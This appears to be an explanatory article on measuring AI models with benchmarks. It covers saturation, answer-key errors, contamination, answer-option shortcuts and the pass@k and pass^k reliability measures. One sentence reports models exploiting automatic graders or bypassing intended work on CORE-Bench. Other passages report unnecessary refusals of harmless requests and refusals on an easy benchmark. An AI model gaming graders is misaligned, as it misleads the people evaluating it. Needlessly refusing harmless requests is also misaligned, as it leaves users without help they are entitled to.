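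The models scored about as well on some of the hardest questions as on easy ones, and their scores varied widely among questions with similar difficulty ratings. When the researchers fitted a Rasch curve to predict scores from these ratings, R² was about −0.22, which means the curve's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average score every time.

This was strong evidence that those models did not share the human order of difficulty. It was weaker evidence against item response theory, because the theory normally estimates difficulty from the test-takers' own answers rather than from judges' ratings. The researchers also tried measuring difficulty by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that OpenAI's o1 used while reasoning about a question. That raised R² to 0.10, which is still poor. The models are now more than two years old, so the exact pattern may differ for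 newer models.

In 2026, most people still get nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, while many models do much better on GPQA. No single scale can place both tests correctly for both groups. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker, which it calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability model predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single index did.

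The four-part model's table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6% full, so several different solutions fit the data. The researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

A single ranking works better when we compare only models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models. For pairs of benchmarks, they tested whether one ability score per model predicted its answers as well as two separate scores. They judged the predictions by the chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one. Using two scores raised this chance by only 0.011 on average for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The increase was 0.062 when one benchmark measured refusal of harmful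 requests and the other measured unnecessary refusal of harmless ones, because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

Models still specialize somewhat within the capability benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A linked scale is a reasonable guide to which of two models is generally stronger, but tests of a particular kind of work are a better guide to choosing a model for that work.

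### When the best models tie

On a saturated benchmark, the best models are statistically tied and close to the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, calls a benchmark stagnated if the best models are tied but well below the ceiling. For example, models may all be stuck at 40%, and a new kind of model may later score higher than the rest. The paper's presentation slides say the first version of ARC-AGI recovered in this way.

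A benchmark can still rank models that all outperform people if their scores clearly differ, so the definition of saturation does not include reaching human performance.

The researchers also propose a saturation index, which compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models. They divide the difference by its standard error to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls toward 0 as the difference grows.

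For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the calculation is:

1. OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2%, and the fifth-best model, Claude Opus 4, scored 98.2%. The difference is 0.010.
2. The researchers use the square root of the number of items, about 22.4, as the effective size of the test. The standard error of the difference is then √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018)/22.4], or 0.0338.
3. R is 0.010/0.0338, or 0.2955 before rounding.
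4. The index is exp(−0.2955²), or about 0.92, which the researchers class as very high saturation.

The square root has a large effect. If the formula used the full 500 items instead of their square root, R would be about 1.4 and the index about 0.14, which the researchers would class as low. They use the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically.

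For MATH-500, we can check the result without choosing an effective size. Claude got 9 problems wrong and o3 got 4. The evidence for o3 is strongest if Claude also missed all 4 of the problems o3 missed, which leaves five that only o3 solved. If the models were equally good, all five would favor the same model one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold even in o3's best case, so MATH-500 can't show which of the two is better.

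The discount is harder to defend for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions. The top five models were spread over 11.4 percentage points, but the researchers' method treats the test as if it had only 50 questions. The resulting R is 1.23, below the 1.96 they require to call two models different. With all 2,500 questions, R would be about 8.7. The index of 0.22 correctly puts this benchmark among the less saturated ones, but greatly understates how well it separates the models.

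A test can also have a high index when models score well below its maximum. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had an index of 0.99 with the leading models at about 79%. Because the index uses the best model's score as the ceiling, readers need the scores themselves to tell whether models have mastered a test or stopped improving below its maximum.

If five models all score 100%, both the difference and its standard error are zero, so R is zero divided by zero. In such cases, a small number is added to the denominator, which makes R zero and the index 1. This is sensible for ranking, since the benchmark gives no reason to prefer any of the five.

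### Sixty benchmarks compared

The researchers calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that appear often in AI developers' reports. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

These counts depend on how the effective size is defined. When the researchers used the full number of items instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five categories. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

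The choice of models matters too. Desai and colleagues used a simpler rule, dropping a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best and median models was below 0.05 on a normalized scale. This removed only four of their 56 benchmarks. Their benchmarks were different, and many measured safety, but their models also ranged from very small to very large. A test on which the five best models tie can still be useful to someone choosing between small models that run on a phone.

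Saturation was high in 54.5% of benchmarks more than 60 months old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed all the properties together. The researchers suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to familiar tests. Older tests may instead be more saturated because they were written for weaker models, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

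Larger tests had lower saturation. This is partly due to the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same difference in scores. Using larger tests is still good advice, since they can detect smaller differences if their items are hard enough that the models get some wrong.

The study included too few private benchmarks to show whether they last longer than public ones. Many people expect them to, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. The study found no detectable difference, and the slides list private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Given that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, there was about a 7% chance that none of the four would be, even if privacy made no difference.

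Saturation also did not differ meaningfully between the 28 benchmarks with a fixed set of answers and the 31 that ask for free responses. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

The researchers argue that if a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined task, top models that all score near its maximum may have mastered that task. They therefore do not treat saturation as a fault in itself. A test of four-digit addition can't rank pocket calculators because they all get every sum right, so a buyer can choose by price or speed instead.

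The argument depends on the benchmark being valid, and the index doesn't measure validity. The researchers found documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. MATH-500 is one of them, listed for contamination, so the near-perfect scores of its top five models are weaker evidence of mastery than they appear.

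## Can a perfect score come from something other than ability?

A model can match an answer key without having the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. It may repeat the key's mistakes, have seen the answers in training, or find a shortcut to them. Researchers check for each of these in a different way.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and its answer key is wrong on 5% of them. A solver who is always right loses 25 marks and scores 95%. To score 100%, a model has to give the key's wrong answer on all 25 of those items. Luck can't realistically explain that, because if each item had four options and the model chose at random among the three wrong ones, it would match all 25 answers about once in 850 billion attempts. Either the model was exposed to the answer key, or it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it, perhaps because both relied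 on the same textbook.

The best-known audit of this kind concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 questions from each subject. The experts looked for each question's original source and judged whether the wording was clear, exactly one option was right, and the answer key named that option. The 5,700 reviewed questions are called MMLU-Redux.

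After weighting the subjects by size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Of all the questions, 1.42% have a plainly wrong key, 2.91% have an unclear question or unclear options, 1.54% have more than one correct option, and 0.62% have none. A solver who is always right would be marked wrong on the 1.42%, but might guess what the question writer had in mind on the other faulty questions. The best possible score without copying the key is therefore between 93.5% and 98.6%.

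The faults vary widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty and 33 had the wrong answer marked as correct, possibly because of errors in copying them from a textbook. In college chemistry, some questions ran over several lines, and the copying process turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no faults in the sample.

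Removing the faulty questions raised many scores. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went from 57% to 93%, and from 16th place to a tie for first. In logical fallacies, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo went from 87% to 100%, so all the answers marked wrong had been on faulty questions. That score covers 74 questions, too few to rule out an error rate of up to 4%.

On some subjects, such as professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence of memorization. The evidence is weak because 20 of the 31 faulty questions in those two subjects have more than one correct option, and a model can match the answer key on such a question without having seen it before. Repeated matches with plainly wrong keys would be much stronger evidence.

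### The errors that remained

Faulty questions can also hide real mistakes, because people tend to blame the last few percent of errors on the test. To check whether that was fair, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several leading models questions from 15 older benchmarks. They inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks because a reliable model should score 100% on them.

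Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. The paper says that 5% of GSM8K is faulty, although the counts in its own table come to about 9%. On the Winograd schema challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, faulty questions accounted for only 10% of the apparent errors, and the rest were real mistakes by the models.

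Some of the real errors followed a pattern:

- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. It correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.
- Three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. One of them stated the correct order just before giving the wrong answer.
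- Most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They thought that "it" was the pen.

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The cleaning also produced some perfect scores. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered all 273 remaining SVAMP questions correctly at its high reasoning setting, which puts its error rate on such questions below about 1.1%.

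Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if some model disagreed with the answer key, so they would have missed any question where every model gave the same wrong answer as the key. A perfect score can therefore include wrong answers that this method doesn't catch. Having experts read every question avoids this problem, but it is slow and experts make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues' project and MMLU-Redux had 100 high-school mathematics questions in common, and their labels differed on one, where an MMLU-Redux expert had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

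Harder and newer benchmarks have faulty items as well, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

### Questions the model has seen before

The most direct check for contamination would be to search a model's training data for the test questions, but developers rarely publish that data. Outsiders can search the web instead. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) searched for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, online in exact or nearly exact form. Models tended to be more accurate on questions that were online. But a web search can't show whether a particular model trained on a page, and this one missed many copies that people found by hand.

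Another approach is to write a second benchmark with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that relied on remembered answers will score lower on the new questions, while one that can do the work will score about the same. The comparison is fair only if the second benchmark is no harder than the original, so most of the effort goes into matching the two.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test modeled closely on GSM8K. People wrote each problem without help from language models, using three GSM8K problems as examples and aiming for a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all reviews. The researchers kept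 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

They tested in three ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier. Two older models, which could not have trained on GSM8K because they came out before it, did about equally well on both sets.

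The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8%. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2's score fell 6%, but it still solved more than half of them.

The developers of the models that showed no drop may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been trained on the problems but been good enough to solve new ones anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. If they are right, a contaminated model's score can still reflect its ability.

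A developer can also inflate a score without training on the test itself, for example by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign of having seen it, tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability.

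### A new exam every year

Competitions supply new questions, so researchers don't have to write a matching version of an existing test. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME in *MathArena*. To allow for differences in difficulty, they predicted each model's 2024 score by assuming that it would rank as high among the human contestants that year as it did in 2025.

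Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap between the two years was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. The researchers conclude that AIME 2024 had leaked into the training data of most leading models.

Contamination is the best explanation for a gap of 60 points and a likely but less certain one for the smaller gaps. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and all the models took the same ones. If the 2024 problems happened to suit models better than they suited people, every model would look inflated. The HMMT comparison makes this less likely but can't rule it out on its own.

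Even a new exam can contain problems that resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found 8 such problems among the 30 on AIME 2025 and 1 among the 30 on HMMT 2025. Most were among the easier problems, so they probably made little difference to the scores.

An easier check is to change the numbers or wording of existing questions. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the effect of these changes varied between models. On slightly altered GSM8K questions, reasoning errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 for Mistral 7B and about 1 for GPT-4o. They fell by 2 points for both Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. Since altering a question shouldn't make it easier to solve, a difference of a point or two in either direction may be noise.

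Later models generally hold up better. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded mathematics problems. Smaller models' scores fell by 9 to 11%, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable. Like the results on GSM1k, this suggests that strong models don't depend on the exact wording of familiar school problems, though they may still have seen those problems before.

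### Answers that don't need the question

On a multiple-choice test, a model may be able to pick the right option without doing the task. The simplest check is to hide the question and show only the options. If the options contain no clues to the answer, a model should be right about 25% of the time on a four-option test.

Song and Park did this in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), using three small open-weight models and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of questions that the models could answer from the options alone. The estimate assumes that they guessed at random on the rest, so a score of s% with the question hidden gives a share of (s − 25)/75.

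| Benchmark | Score with the question | Score with the question hidden | Answerable from the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, continuations of short scenes | 73.3% | 58.0% | 44% |
| ARC, school science (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 91.4% | 40.5% | 21% |
| MMLU, 57 academic subjects | 60.2% | 32.5% | 10% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 83.4% | 26.7% | 2% |

HellaSwag's answer choices probably give the most clues to the correct answer, because a language model wrote the wrong endings and some of them sound odd even without the scene they are supposed to continue.

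A model can score above 25% even when the options don't give away the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the same kind of test on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the question hidden, but only because it chose option A 92% of the time and A was the right answer slightly more often than the others. To correct for such habits, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that chooses by position alone will average exactly 25% across the four versions, so anything above that comes from the content of the options.

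Ovcharov also tried to repair the exam by removing every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. With only the options visible, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Preferences for certain answer positions did not explain this. Removing the shortcuts that one model can use may therefore leave many that a stronger model can use, and the results from the small models in Song and Park's audit probably understate how well current models could exploit shortcuts.

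GPT-5.6 may have been using real legal knowledge. The options in this exam are complete statements about the law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognize the first phrase and not the second. This takes knowledge of the law, but not the ability to apply it to a question. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, the options refer to statements in the question (such as "i and iii"), and models did no better than chance without the question.

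Balepur and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Suppose a model sees only the answer options, which are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. It might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. To tell these apart, the researchers asked models to guess the hidden question, and counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right option but guessed the wrong question.

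Shortcuts in the answer options alone are unlikely to produce a perfect score, since even GPT-5.6 missed nearly half of the judges' questions when it could see only the options. Shortcuts mainly reduce the number of items that test what the designers intended. If a model can answer half of a 198-item test from the options, only 99 items test the intended ability, and the highest plausible error rate behind a perfect score on those items rises from 1.5% to 3.0%.

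Free-response questions remove the answer options but still allow some shortcuts. A model may guess a formula from a familiar pattern, or try many cases by brute force, when the designers wanted a derivation. Whether this is a fault depends on what the question is meant to test. When *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) extended its audit of such shortcuts to factual recall questions, an early version flagged 75.5% of the answers, because those questions are meant to be answered from memory. Models can also exploit weaknesses in automatic graders or bypass the intended work, as they did on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research.

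### What each check can rule out

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts re-mark every item | Most wrong keys | Contamination, shortcuts, and mistakes that the experts share with the key |
| Researchers inspect items on which a model disagrees with the key | Wrong keys that at least one model did not match | Wrong keys that every model matched |
| Models take a new twin of the test | A large boost from familiarity with the old items | Contamination that did not affect the score, small boosts, and shortcuts that work on both tests |
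| Models answer with the question hidden | Useful clues in the options, for those models | Clues that only stronger models can use, and shortcuts that need the question |

A matched test of 1,205 questions can detect only fairly large drops from the original benchmark. For a model that scores about 95% on both tests, the difference between the scores has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so a one-point boost to the original score would probably go unnoticed.

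A bad result doesn't always reveal the cause either. A model that does well with the question hidden may be using clues in the options or remembering the item from training. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which examines a multiple-choice benchmark for models that take images, can put a bound on the combined effect of such causes but can't separate them.

GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both got perfect scores on AIME 2025. Contamination is the hardest of the three causes to exclude, because both models came out months after the problems and answers went online. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, with no options to choose from, so a blind guess would almost never be right. Thousands of contestants take the exam, so an error in the answer key would probably be noticed soon. A competition held after the models' release would be a better test.

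## Will a model that succeeded once succeed again?

When de Winter and colleagues gave o1-preview Question 16 of the Dutch exam twenty more times, it answered correctly 12 times. At that rate, someone who can check the answers and try again will almost certainly get a correct one within four attempts, but four correct answers in a row are unlikely.

Researchers use a different measure for each of these needs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

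Testers estimate both from n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded. They calculate what would happen if they drew k of the recorded attempts at random, without putting any back:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Question 16 has a pass@1 of 60%, and there are 4,845 ways to choose four of its twenty attempts. All four are wrong in 70 of them and all four are right in 495, so pass@4 is 98.6% and pass^4 is 10.2%.

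Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is simpler, but it overestimates pass^4 on average. The observed rate is too high in some tests and too low in others, and the fourth power magnifies the overestimates more than the underestimates. If a model succeeds half the time and testers record six attempts, this shortcut gives 13% on average, while the formula above gives the true value, 6.25%, on average.

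Chen, Tworek and colleagues used this estimator for pass@k in 2021 to test models that write code. The measure suits programming because automatic tests can often show which of several attempts works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools while dealing with a customer. An airline's agent has to handle the same request correctly every time, because the customer can't choose the best of several attempts.

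### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A has a 98% chance of success on every item, while model B always succeeds on 98% of items and always fails on the other 2%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 98% | 98% |
| pass@4 | almost 100% | 98% |
| pass^4 | 92% | 98% |
| pass^20 | 67% | 98% |

On a test of 30 randomly chosen items, each model has about a 55% chance of a perfect score, so one run can't distinguish them. But if both get a perfect score and then retake the same test, model B is certain to get another, while model A still has only about a 55% chance. If each model is instead rerun on the items it got wrong, model A will get nearly all of them right and model B will get none.

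The two models' errors also have different remedies. If a user asks model A each question three times and takes the majority answer, its error rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%. Repeating questions doesn't lower model B's error rate, so its user would do better to find out which items it fails and give those to a person or another model.

### Missing points in competition mathematics

In 2025, Epoch AI had models attempt problems repeatedly to find out why the best ones were still losing points in mathematics competitions. It combined two sets of difficulty ratings into one scale and applied it to that year's AIME, USAMO (the US olympiad) and International Mathematical Olympiad. Several models scored above 95% on AIME problems 1 to 13, which were rated 2 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest on the last two problems of each AIME paper, which were rated 6, at 69%.

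There were only four such problems, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 solved every one at least once, so Epoch AI attributed the missing points to a lack of reliability rather than capability. A score of 69% on 16 attempts means 11 successes and 5 failures. Each problem had at most three failures, so the five failures were spread over at least two problems. GPT-5 therefore solved at most two of the four problems on every attempt, and its pass^4 was at most 50% even though its pass@4 was 100%.

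Four problems is a small sample, so Epoch AI also looked at the harder half of HMMT, the student-run competition. GPT-5 scored 78% on these 15 problems and solved all but one at least once. It may still be able to solve the remaining one, because a model with a 25% chance of solving a problem will fail four times in a row about 32% of the time.

OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 100% on AIME 2025, including the four problems that GPT-5 solved only some of the time. This fits the view that GPT-5 was already close to mastering them, but the later model may also have been more capable or have seen the answers.

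By contrast, no model in 2025 had solved either of the hardest olympiad problems, the two rated 9, even once. Epoch AI also ran the public version of Google's Deep Think ten times on each of two hard problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it failed every time. Ten failures on a problem don't rule out a success rate as high as 26%, by the same calculation that bounds the error rate behind a perfect score. But without any successes, there was no reason to attribute the failures to unreliability.

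### Changing the question slightly

Repeating a prompt measures only the variation that comes from the model's random choice of words. Without that randomness, the model would give the same answer every time, and its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 would be equal. Its answer might still change if a user phrased the question differently. Variant tests check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter.

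The best-known early example is GSM-Symbolic, a set of problems that Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues generated in 2024 from templates of GSM8K questions. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. Stronger models have since been much more consistent on reworded school problems.

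Newer variant tests, such as JaggedBench (2026), mostly alter difficult problems like those in mathematics competitions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead combines variants of easy questions with repeated attempts.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind launched this benchmark on November 24, 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original "seed" prompt and three variants. The prompts in 79 of the families include images. In one family, the model must list the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign with colored lettering. In other prompts from that family, it must list the color of every vowel, or of the second letter of each word.

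The researchers wanted tasks that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. Four people tried each seed prompt using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers dropped a family if fewer than three people solved its seed. They then removed another 115 families for ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers and similar faults. On the remaining seeds, individual people answered correctly 90.8% of the time.

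Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models, without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the answers. They calculated pass@4 and pass^4 for each prompt, and then combined the results within each family:

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^4 = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

a₁ to a₄ are the pass@4 values of the four prompts, and r₁ to r₄ are their pass^4 values. Family pass@4 is therefore the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 succeed. Suppose a model solves three prompts on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six. The fourth prompt's pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the failed attempt. The family pass^4 is also 33%, while the family pass@4 is 100%.

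These are the results for the five models with the highest family pass^4, Anthropic's best model and the lowest-ranked of the 18, each at its highest tested reasoning setting:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
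| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Their margins of error on that measure are 4 to 6 points, so the order of neighboring models in the table is uncertain.

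Even a small error rate makes sixteen successes in a row hard to achieve. If the top five models had spread their errors evenly over all attempts, they would have averaged only about 60% on this standard. They did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few prompts.

GPT-6.2 Astra is almost a real example of model B. Its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so it either solved nearly every prompt on all four attempts or failed it on all four. It consistently failed about 11 of the 544 prompts. If nearly all of those were in different families, about 10 of the 136 families would contain a consistent failure, which would roughly account for its family pass^4 being 7.6 points below 100%.

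A model can reach a family pass@4 of 100% without being able to solve every prompt, because one success on any of the four prompts is enough. If it always solves three of the prompts and never solves the fourth, its family pass^4 is zero, and repeating the fourth prompt won't help. This complicates the main conclusion of Kelly and colleagues, who call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the "Family Reliability Gap". They argue that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying capability, because family pass@4 is at or near 100%. The pass@4 for single prompts is a better guide to what a model can do, and no model in the study reached 100% on it. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts it solved only some of the time.

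Nobody measured people by the same standard. The human testers tried each seed once and never saw the variants. On 86 of the 136 seeds, all four testers were right, but that doesn't show whether one person would get the same seed right four times.

### Where the failures were

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many of these answers were off by one or had only one wrong element. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, agreed with it on the cause in 84% of cases.

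On the original pool of seeds, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models.

A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail others in the same family. The correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models, whereas Qiu estimated 0.74 for a small model on GSM-Symbolic. By the design effect formula, the 544 prompts provide as much information as roughly 340 to 430 independent ones, so each variant adds a good deal.

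However, different models tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three prompts only 11 times in total. Chance can't explain that, so something about that variant must be hard for models. Reviewers judged that it had a clear answer and the same logic as the other three, but people attempted only the seed prompts, so we don't know whether they would have found it harder too.

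### What extra reasoning changes

Kelly and colleagues also ran each of the 18 models at a low reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 was 97.9% at both its low and its highest setting, but its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. More reasoning mainly made the model more consistent on prompts it could already solve at least once in four attempts. Family pass^4 rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. Reasoning was still short at the highest setting, averaging 204 tokens, compared with 14 at the low setting.

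The gains were mostly in mathematics and in following rules step by step. For Gemini 4 Carbon, family pass^4 in this category rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over all 18 models, object counting improved by 1.9 points. This is probably because a model can catch an error in its working by rechecking it, but more reasoning about a misread image still starts from the misreading.

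Some models did no better at higher settings. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at its low setting and 85.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error, although the highest setting used about 12 times as many tokens.

### Prompts chosen because models failed them

The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to each variant, using a panel of seven models. An error rate of 3% on the finished benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 3% of easy questions wrong. If only one in ten candidate prompts had passed this filter, for example, and a newer model would have made no mistakes on the rejected ones, its 3% error rate on the benchmark would be 0.3% across all the candidates. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected tasks to expose blind spots and that the benchmark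 is not a fair sample of everyday questions.

Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the researchers didn't choose prompts because those models had failed them. Differences between those models' repeated attempts are therefore real evidence of inconsistency. But models share weaknesses, so prompts that the older models failed are probably harder than average for the newer ones too.

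The selection also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, has a pass@1 of 84.5%, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 97.8%. That gap probably overstates the progress between them, because some prompts are in the benchmark only because GPT-5.5 failed them, perhaps sometimes by bad luck. The panel had three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, this would favor OpenAI in the ranking.

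Refusals also lowered the scores of Anthropic's models, since the researchers counted them as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, and counting those as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

The benchmark will need new prompts as models improve. Google DeepMind has opened a public contest, running until December 15, to collect everyday questions that leading models still get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

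### Longer tasks and unclear requests

Rojas also points out that a model that is right 96 to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, a model with 96% accuracy will fail more than half of 17-step tasks, and one with 98% accuracy will fail more than half of 35-step tasks. This calculation doesn't predict how often these models will fail, because the 96 to 98% comes from prompts chosen to be troublesome, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

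Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tested agents directly and found that they were inconsistent, with a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on highly structured tasks and barely visible on open-ended ones. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

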